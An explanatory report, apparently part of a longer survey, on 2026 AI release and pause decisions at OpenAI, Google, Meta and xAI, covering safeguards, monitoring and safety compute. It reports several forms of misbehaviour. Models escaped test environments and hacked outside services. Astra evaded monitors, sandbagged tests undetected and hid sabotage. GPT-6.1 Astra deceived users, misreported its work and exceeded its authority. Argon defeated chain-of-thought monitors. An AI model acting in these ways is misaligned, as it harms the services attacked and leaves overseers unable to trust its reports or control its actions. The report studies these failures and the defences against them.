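OpenAI also slowed its training in 2026, but partly because of an accident. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, some of its models broke out of a controlled environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code, and four other services. On August 7, OpenAI announced that Astra, a different, unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which none of its models had reached before.

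OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. At the end of the month it shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October.

### Four weeks from doubt to release

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the evening of August 6, after several days of strong test results and an expert assessment, and wrote the next day that it could not rule out Critical abilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests. It also told the White House it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk.

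On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It gave no dates for the pause, which seems to have ended before the public heard of it. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Smaller runs and tests continued so that staff could check the safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour.

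OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after introducing new safety and security requirements, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. It reported this on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it also announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

The release came two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called GPT-6 Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. Because the release was broad, the main limits were on what the model would do rather than who could use it. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Other defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

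OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first making its doubts public. It had not announced a launch date, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay. The company says it delayed parts of the development and the release. But Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause affected later ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The large run was meant for future versions of Astra, so the September release did not depend on it.

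### The evidence for a Critical rating

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without step-by-step human guidance, either exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can develop exploits for publicly known flaws. Its training data might have included the answers, so OpenAI built an internal version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the software's maintainers. In separate expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits.

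OpenAI published results for one browser and one operating system, which falls a little short of showing success against many systems. It may have had more evidence, and it had good reason not to publish the details. A company that wanted to avoid the higher rating could have used the word "many" to keep Astra at High, with fewer obligations during development. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4. The higher rating also benefited OpenAI by advertising how capable the model was.

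### What the framework required and what the incident prompted

OpenAI often described the July incident and the Astra finding together, but most of their effects can be separated using the order of events.

| Measure | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Pause on running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | The July incident |
| Stronger isolation and network controls for research | The July incident, with the strictest version for Astra and cyber work after August 7 |
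| Two-week pause in RL training | Both, according to OpenAI in August |
| Pause on Astra work below the new security standard | The August 7 finding |
| Monitoring of all Astra use with tools, beyond training and tests | The August 7 finding |
| Proof of adequate safeguards before release | The Critical rating |

The cause of the two-week pause is unclear. In August, OpenAI cited both events and rapid progress in its research. In September, it said it had paused after the incident to harden its training systems, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also ties the pause to the incident. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said its new measures were not solely a response to the Hugging Face incident. That is plausible, but OpenAI had already stopped some research work before it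 had any finding about Astra.

The framework required OpenAI to have adequate safeguards during Astra's development and to halt development until it had specified them. The commitment to halt had little visible effect. On August 7, OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra and a list of stricter controls in the same post. If that list counted as the specification, the duty to halt ended as soon as it began. OpenAI paused only the work that didn't meet those controls, and it didn't mention the commitment to halt.

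The incident probably did more to change how OpenAI ran its research as a whole. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier RL training, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run with tool use. It later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the July incident. If so, OpenAI already had the protections it needed but had not used them everywhere. Anthropic made a similar mistake when it left its bioweapons classifiers disabled on contractors' platforms.

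### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI's rough estimate is that monitoring adds 20% to the inference compute it covers. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which use more compute, so the overhead varies widely between jobs.

The percentage applies only to inference. In an RL run, the model uses inference to attempt its tasks, and the developer then uses more compute to update the model from the results. If inference made up a hypothetical 60% of a run's compute, monitoring would add 12% to the total.

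Compute for monitoring is more secure than the Superalignment team's was, because that team had to ask for chips and often didn't get them. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL training and tests that involve tools, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a research team that starts such a run has to accept the overhead. The safety budget grows with the work it protects, and nobody has to argue for it each quarter. The compute figure is only an estimate of current use, though, so OpenAI would not break a promise if it fell. A drop could even be good news if engineers had found a way to get the same protection with less compute.

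The Next Web reports that a spokesperson said in August that the cost reflected internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers. In September the company extended monitoring for misbehaviour to all external use of Astra with tools, "with significant compute cost", but did not give a percentage.

The new security standards also delayed research. OpenAI wrote in August that they had caused "great cost and delays", and that a significant number of jobs would stay paused until engineers could move them to better-protected systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which made sense because it needed the results to decide whether other work could resume. Anthropic had argued days earlier that it did not need to pause its most capable models while its safeguards held, so OpenAI could not assume that its closest competitor would slow down too.

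OpenAI warned that the released model's safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, a user might have to review an action before the model could continue. For developers using Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task would stop. A customer running an unattended job overnight could therefore lose hours to a false alarm.

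Some evidence suggests that the monitoring works. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models had escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI ran the replay knowing what had gone wrong, so the result may overstate how well the system works. A new incident in September was a fairer test. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

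### The tests behind the release

To release Astra, OpenAI had to judge that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of criminals using the model and the risk of the model doing harm without being asked to.

The main published figure on misuse comes from tests that used jailbreaks to request forbidden help with cyber tasks. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost a factor of five.

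If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, a persistent attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI backs up the model's own refusals with classifiers and checks on suspicious accounts. But refusals alone could not have justified the release, and OpenAI did not give a comparable figure for all the safeguards combined.

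OpenAI based its test for unauthorised actions on the July incident. It gave models extremely hard tasks and placed decoy targets nearby to see whether they would cheat. Without the safeguards used in public products, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. However, zero attempts in, for example, 100 tests would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. In another test, an automatic reviewer refused an action the model attempted, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal.

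These are large improvements, and the tests measured what the models did rather than what they said they would do. But OpenAI wrote the tests after learning of the July incident, and it had focused Astra's training on respecting restrictions and staying within its authority. The model may have learned to avoid one recognisable kind of mistake and still make others. OpenAI had seen this problem shortly before, when an internal model failed in ways the existing tests did not cover. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused access to that model and built new tests before restoring limited access.

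OpenAI also reported that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on tests without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI said it took the trend seriously but stressed that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors.

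This finding makes one favourable result harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flagging system relied on the model's written reasoning, Astra could have received fewer flags partly because it revealed less there. The decoy test doesn't have this weakness, because staff could see directly whether the model went for a target.

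OpenAI designed the tests that produced these figures, ran them and decided that the results were good enough. It also used outside testers to look for ways around the safeguards. But it did not publish a pass mark for any of the tests, so readers can't tell whether Astra passed easily or whether a refusal rate of 85% would also have been enough.

### A second halt in September

On September 20, a research model in training gained limited, unauthorized access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. A statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* also gives 11 days and says that RL training and internal use resumed on October 1. That length matches the dates if the halt began on the day of the incident, but the dates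 all come from OpenAI. The halt seems to have been narrower than some headlines implied. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describes it as covering training on tasks that involved external tools.

OpenAI announced the restart only on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Until then, for about three weeks, people outside the company could reasonably have believed that the industry's most prominent pause was still in force.

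The September incident also casts doubt on the criteria OpenAI used to end its August pauses. OpenAI had used the first pause to harden and test its research systems. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had welcomed the August pause and argued that a slowdown should last until a safety standard is met, not for a fixed period. OpenAI did set a new standard before restarting the large run, but a model got past the company's restrictions about three weeks after the restart, so either the standard was too low or OpenAI had not applied it everywhere.

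During the second halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. They succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. The company made repairs and cut frontier training off from the internet. It concluded that agents had no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though this does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

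On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let hundreds of agent actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

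OpenAI has also built a faster way to stop work, called Control Room. It gives every research job an identifier, and the software that runs the models must get permission for that job before it produces an answer. The model's output ends within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. A stop no longer depends on whether each research team has built its own off switch. If Control Room itself fails, all requests to the models stop until it recovers. When The Insider reported this, the permission requirement already covered frontier research and was due to cover other work within days.

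### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, with the second halt still in force, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than the company's earlier models at writing and at completing demanding tasks without human help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. But it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas of alignment.

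The model was more deceptive and did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to exceed its authority, going ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe. These faults make each other worse, because a user who gets a false report may not notice that the model has overstepped.

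*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reported its work. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing it from being lazy. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. A model that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use for long tasks, but training it to keep going may also teach it to push past obstacles that people put there on purpose.

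"Didn't quite" suggests a narrow failure, but OpenAI does not seem to have published the scores or the bar. It also hasn't named the person who made the decision. Jain explained the decision publicly, and under the framework OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on releases.

The decision left OpenAI without a product it had expected to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. It came a day before the company's annual developer conference, where OpenAI has often presented new models. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for software developers, who would have valued a model that could finish long jobs on its own. The company still had other new models to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before. A spokesperson said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety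 standards*.

Neither Rai nor Reporter.gr reports what happened afterwards to GPT-6.1 Astra or the pre-trained base model it was built on. OpenAI said it would focus on making future models safer, and it expected them to be more capable still. The name suggests that GPT-6.1 was GPT-6 Astra with further training, rather than a new model trained from scratch. If so, OpenAI could discard the faulty later training and reuse the base, as Anthropic did when it returned Mythos Preview to an earlier copy. OpenAI would then lose months of sales but keep much of the most expensive work.

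It is also unclear whether OpenAI's staff kept using the model. Jain said the company wanted its models to be safe both internally and in public, but had an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. A lower bar for internal use may be a mistake when a model exceeds its authority, since staff can give it access to the company's own code and systems.

### Safety cases and stage reviews

On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. A gate on training matters because both of OpenAI's escapes in 2026 happened before the models involved were released to the public.

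The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring during reinforcement learning. Under them, The Indian Express reports, developers should clean their training tasks, penalise models that try to cheat, and keep the software that grades answers from seeing the model's reasoning. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set the rates at which this would block further work. These checks would make results like Astra's perfect score on the decoy test more convincing, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. OpenAI also recommended keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, so that investigations are reliable.

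These were suggestions for good practice, and OpenAI expected to revise them. They did not cover internal or external deployment. When OpenAI restarted training three days later, it cited security tests, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems as its reasons, not a completed safety case.

By November, Control Room required an approved safety justification for any research job in which a model acts as an agent. This is much stronger than asking staff to complete a document, because an unapproved job should not run at all.

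In its November 18 post, OpenAI set out different protections for each stage of a model's life. During research, it relies mainly on containment, with no live internet connection for frontier training and several layers of isolation. During internal deployment, staff can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems, so OpenAI relies more on alignment tests and real-time monitoring. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse by a very large number of people. According to IT之家, OpenAI accepts that its stricter requirements slow its releases.

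Of the safety reviews between stages, the one before internal deployment could make the biggest difference. It should let OpenAI find faults like those in GPT-6.1 Astra before staff connect the model to sensitive systems, not just before launch. OpenAI already had an alignment test that could block internal use of GPT-6 Astra. How binding the new reviews are depends on the people who run them, and the Safety Advisory Group's involvement is optional. Outsiders may learn more from METR, which is due to assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest RL run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

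### Rules or discretion

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, whose reported faults were dishonesty and overstepping. The simplest explanation is that it compared each model with its predecessor. GPT-6 Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of the published tests, while GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. Requiring each model to behave at least as well as the last is sensible, because the same fault can do more damage in a more capable model.

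But OpenAI did not apply that rule consistently. It released GPT-6 Astra even though the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could reasonably defend this because the problem appeared mostly when it told the model to hide, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra misled users without being told to. Even so, someone had to decide which decline was acceptable. GPT-6.1 Astra might also have behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had been willing to release.

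The framework mattered more for GPT-6 Astra. It gave staff a reason to demand stricter controls on August 7, before they had proof of Critical abilities, and it required adequate safeguards for both development and release. It left OpenAI's leadership to judge when the safeguards were adequate, and leadership was satisfied 27 days after the first doubt.

OpenAI seems to have relied almost entirely on its own discretion in deciding to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The framework has no threshold for dishonesty or for exceeding authority, and Jain spoke of the company's own bar. Staff could have argued that a successor to a Critical model was probably Critical too, and that such a model must not take unauthorised actions, but the reports do not mention this argument. The decision also fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o failure that deception could formally count as a reason to block a launch. It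 may be the first public example of such a block, although OpenAI doesn't seem to have cited the promise.

The people who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra had better evidence than the testers who doubted GPT-4o in 2025. They could cite two measured declines compared with a model already on sale, while the testers could only say that something felt off.

The timing also favored caution. OpenAI had just released several other models, its agents had caused a series of incidents, and Altman had publicly backed a slower pace of development. Launching a model known to be more deceptive would have been embarrassing that week. OpenAI used its discretion cautiously under those conditions, but they will not always hold. If the same test results arrive when OpenAI has no other new model to sell and a competitor has just moved ahead, staff who want to stop the launch will have no published score to cite.

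## Google, Meta and xAI: release decisions with less published detail

Google, Meta and xAI have published less than OpenAI and Anthropic about why they release, limit or withhold a model. Of the three, Google comes closest to a full account. In 2026 it gave its strongest model to a small group before selling it widely, and published a long safety report.

### What Google's framework requires

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two kinds of threshold. At a Critical Capability Level, a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for example by giving substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks. Tracked Capability Levels, which are new in this version, cover risks that are significant but less than severe. A model reaches the Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness when Google cannot rule out that, without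 more safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control.

Google also sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a Critical level before the next full assessment. When a model passes one, Google assesses how close the model is to the Critical level and forms a response plan. Most plans will add safeguards. But if Google thinks the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the Critical level, the plan may include changing the threshold that triggered the warning. This is reasonable if the warning came too early.

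Once a model reaches a Critical level, Google must write a safety case, and "the appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before external deployment. The governance section is one paragraph and names no committee or official, whereas the February 2025 version listed several councils. The sections on assessing and reducing risk include no budget, headcount or deadline. The closest thing to a staffing rule is "dedicated insider risk teams", given as an example of what stronger security may include.

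Google requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. It can keep developing a model and using it internally without them, as long as it considers the weights secure enough. OpenAI's framework is stricter because it requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. For models that might evade oversight or speed up AI research, Google's governance function must also approve "high-risk internal deployments".

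Google can meet the security condition by applying the level of security it recommends, matching the security of other models with similar abilities, or deciding that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. A model reaches Google's highest threshold when it can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost. Google recommends exceptional security for such a model but stresses that the whole industry must adopt it. Anthropic similarly turned its hardest requirements into industry recommendations.

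### The restricted launch of Gemini 4 Argon

Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, but at first gave access only to vetted cybersecurity defenders in its Fairwind Program. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* attributes the limit to Google's fear that people could misuse the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities. Google said it would improve the guardrails and expand access gradually while taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access.

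According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, Google wanted stronger safeguards against misuse and prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads), stronger monitoring for misalignment, and stronger sandboxes to isolate models from other systems.

On October 13, Google released Argon to paying developers, businesses and subscribers, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*. The company also said it would open Fairwind to hundreds more partners, who get a version without the cyber guardrails. That should help more defenders repair their systems, but it also creates more organisations where an employee or intruder could misuse the model.

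Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was "approaching" the Critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological information, as well as the Tracked level for stealth. This finding appears in the summary of Google DeepMind's 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

The word "approaching" weakens this statement, because a model can approach a level and still be clearly below it. By contrast, Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 to a higher standard because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold. Under Google's framework, a model that is only approaching a level may need just a response plan, while a model at a Critical level also needs a safety case. The summary leaves unclear which of these duties applied to Argon.

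Still, the cyber finding very probably changed the release. Google gave early access to the people best placed to use the model for defence and made everyone else wait while it worked on guardrails. The government process may also have contributed to the wait. The delay did Google little harm, because general access came 13 days later and Google could collect feedback from early users in the meantime. But CNA describes Google as trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays, so some people inside the company probably opposed losing even two weeks of sales.

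Google built a monitoring platform for AI agents that alerts a dedicated response team, but thezvi's account gives no cost or headcount. He writes that Google kept its descriptions of safeguards vague to protect trade secrets. Neither The Indian Express nor Hindustan Times reports a target that Google had to meet in any of the four areas before widening access.

Google had pass marks of some kind, since it wrote in the model card that attack exercises "satisfied required launch thresholds". But thezvi complains that he often could not tell what the scores in the safety report meant. He also noticed that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor in two areas. A developer that picks a different predecessor for each test can keep such a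 decline out of its published results.

Some of Google's other findings had no visible effect on the release. Argon was much more likely than earlier models to recognise that it was being tested. It could often defeat chain-of-thought monitoring when it had a reason to, although doing so hurt its performance on hard tasks. Google also monitors the model's actions, and may have judged that this was enough.

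Google also concluded that AI was automating some parts of its AI research but not significantly accelerating it from end to end. Reassuring conclusions deserve as much scrutiny as alarming ones because they allow a release to proceed without extra work.

An incident may also have influenced the launch. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* mentions a September Wall Street Journal report that Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies. By the end of that month, Google had included sandboxes in its list of safeguards to strengthen. The timing suggests a connection, but Engadget does not report one, or any pause in training like OpenAI's.

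### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document that summarises how a developer built and tested a model. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments. On April 2, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but Google had still not published it a week later.

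According to the MIT AI Agent Index, Google later concluded that the model had not crossed its thresholds for autonomy or for uplift, meaning help to people trying to cause harm. If that was right, Google had no finding that required it to hold the model back. But it could have given Fortune the same answer if it had found something serious in its tests, and in early April nobody outside the company could tell whether it had.

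Google has since published much more. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated Google's account of biological and chemical tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed and Anthropic's account for Claude Opus 4 as highly detailed. In November, Google DeepMind issued a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Its *Model cards* page dates the current card for Argon to October 13, 2026, the day of the wide release.

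### Meta's delay of Muse

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote on September 15, 2026 that Meta had delayed Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security". The full post appears in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026). In it, Zuckerberg doesn't explain what Meta found, whether the finding met a threshold, who decided on the delay or how many people worked on the problem.

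It is unclear which product Zuckerberg meant, because Meta uses the Muse name for more than one. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar* (2026) describes it as Meta's personal AI agent, while ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls it an advanced AI model. The second article also says that Meta used the time for further safety tests and security reviews, which is plausible but goes beyond the post.

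If Zuckerberg's account is accurate, Meta held the product back for longer than the six weeks Anthropic delayed its next pre-training run. But the two delays are hard to compare, since Meta may have continued training better models while it held Muse back. Zuckerberg also had a reason to describe the delay as a safety decision. Amodei had just called for the industry to slow down, and Zuckerberg was arguing that each company could set a safe pace by itself.

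His main argument was that companies already have strong incentives to be careful, because they face liability if their models cause harm and people won't want agents that don't do what they ask. This is persuasive for faults that users notice and dislike, but less so for faults they enjoy, as OpenAI found when users preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta had committed the "significant majority" of its compute to serving people rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement. This limits the compute left for research but doesn't reserve any of it for safety. If Meta used 70% of its compute (an invented figure) to serve users, it could still use the other 30% entirely to make its models more capable. Meta would also have a commercial reason for the commitment, since it would expect to earn money from AI by serving users.

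Meta's written rules may or may not have played a part in the delay. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 developers' frameworks and lists Meta's among the eight with conditions for halting development. Zuckerberg did not mention a framework and called the delay part of Meta's "day-to-day work", so it looks more like an ordinary management decision. All 12 policies also have provisions on accountability, but that category reveals little about who decides or who pays, since it includes Google's policy, whose current governance section names nobody. Meta may have changed its terms since METR made the comparison.

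Meta has published more about at least one other release. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines Meta's Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report alongside similar documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It argues that readers should be able to follow a developer's reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Zuckerberg's post doesn't meet that standard because it reports a delay without the measurement that led to it.

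### xAI's Grok model cards

METR's comparison lists xAI among the companies with provisions on accountability and on updating their policies, but not among those with conditions for halting development. It also omits xAI from the lists of companies with provisions on how often to test models and how to draw out their full abilities. xAI may have added such rules after the comparison.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated August 20, reports tests of versions that customers could already use. It describes safeguards such as refusing requests that would make it easier to develop cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A card published after release can help customers understand the product, but it comes too late for outsiders to question the decision to release it.

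A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) stated that the company had evaluated a nearly final version of the model before release. The evaluations covered potential for abuse, worrying behavioural tendencies, and abilities with both harmful and legitimate uses. This timing is better evidence of a working gate, since the people approving the release could have seen the results.

Testing before release is a gate only if a bad enough result would stop the launch. xAI doesn't seem to have described any case where its tests delayed or restricted a version of Grok. Perhaps the tests never found anything serious, or staff fixed the problems they found, or the company released models despite them. Testing a nearly final version also leaves little time to build missing safeguards without delaying the release, a problem Anthropic avoided with Opus 4 by starting a generation earlier.

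### What outsiders can infer from missing details

The table separates what each company published from the effect that outsiders could see.

| Release | Published finding | Visible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon: dangerous abilities | Might be approaching three thresholds | Restricted access for 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon: awareness of tests and ability to defeat reasoning monitors | Both reported | None on the release |
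| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None by April 9, 2025, then "not crossed" for autonomy and uplift | None |
| Muse | None in Zuckerberg's account of the delay | Delay of several months |
| Grok 4 | Test results in a card published after release | None |
| Grok 4 Fast | Results of tests run before release | None |

A company with "None" in the last column may still have responded to its findings, for example by retraining a model or adding a filter without moving the launch date. Companies also have good reason to withhold some findings, since a detailed account of how a model helps with an attack could help an attacker.

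Google abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro in September 2026, three months after its planned release, and CNA reports no safety reason. This may have been an ordinary business decision, so it shouldn't be counted as caution, but the lack of a reported safety reason doesn't rule out safety concerns.

A company's failure to publish is more informative when it has promised to do so. The missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was fair evidence that Google could miss its own disclosure commitments. It was much weaker evidence that Google had not tested the model, and Google appears to have tested it.

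The same caution applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose disclosures can make them look better or worse than companies that publish less. Suppose three companies each have ten serious findings and act on six. The first publishes all ten and appears to have ignored four, the second publishes only the six it acted on and appears to have ignored none, and the third publishes nothing, so outsiders can say almost nothing about it.

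Anthropic looks worse because it admitted that its bioweapons classifiers had been off for contractors and that reviewers had dismissed correct warnings. A company that had the same faults but disclosed less would have escaped that criticism. But Anthropic and OpenAI also chose when to publish and how to explain their decisions, often after they had fixed the problem. That tends to make them look better. Reporters have also interviewed dozens of OpenAI employees, so the company's public record includes some failures it would not have volunteered.

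A fairer comparison would start with a list of cases that companies could not select after seeing the results. Google, for example, could publish every case in a year when a model passed one of its alert thresholds, with the response plan and the date staff completed it. If Meta and xAI did the same for their own warning levels, outsiders could count the findings that led to no change as well as those that delayed a release.

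## How much developers spend on safety and how it can be counted

Anthropic has published one of the few figures for how much computing power an AI developer devotes to safety. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work. The estimate comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, posted on September 17, in which Anthropic proposed that developers measure how they divide their compute, how much of their research AI carries out, and how well people oversee AI agents.

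The sample covered only July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). It also relied on best-effort labels of what each job was for, as the economist Li Gan points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic called the estimate conservative because, when compute advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work.

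Press reports soon gave conflicting accounts of the number. A Reuters report carried by CNA gives a second figure of 12%, which is safety's share of the compute used for research done by AI itself. EconoTimes reported that AI-driven research took 12% of all research compute, which would not measure safety's share. The Reuters version is more likely, since Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) agrees with it. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6–12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring", which makes a share of research compute sound like a share of all compute. Epoch AI estimated that research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If that still held in July, 6% of research compute would be about 3.6% of the total.

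### Money and chips

The Indian Express reported that Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in its draft prospectus and told investors that the returns were unclear. The public version from October seems to have no figure either, since Gan uses it for detailed compute accounts but takes the safety share from the September post. Anthropic writes in the filing that it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so it may not routinely produce a safety figure. thezvi thinks the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing. A company selling shares has a motive to do that, so the missing figure is only weak evidence that the spending is small.

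Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). Gan finds that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in that period, so at least 73% went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If all of that were research, and the July week were typical, safety would have received roughly $390 million of compute in six months. Free users must have used some of that 73%, which would lower the estimate. Salaries would add to the total and may be the larger cost for some safety teams.

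OpenAI's spending on safety is harder to determine. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, reportedly told MIT Technology Review in September that 5–10% of compute had moved from training new models to safety. That could be a percentage of all compute or only of the compute used to train new models. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute and used 40 of them to train new models, the shift would be 5–10 units on the first reading and 2–4 on the second. The figure also describes a change, so it doesn't give the present safety share unless the earlier share is known.

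Compute that a company takes from a risky model doesn't necessarily go to safety. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra on August 7, its compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but its compute for other models rose by 17.2%. That increase offset about 85% of the fall, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the compute in OpenAI's analysis, and that the total fell by about 2%. Some of the work on other models may have been safety research, but the figures don't include a separate count of it.

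The table sets these figures beside two from earlier cases.

| Figure | What it counts | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
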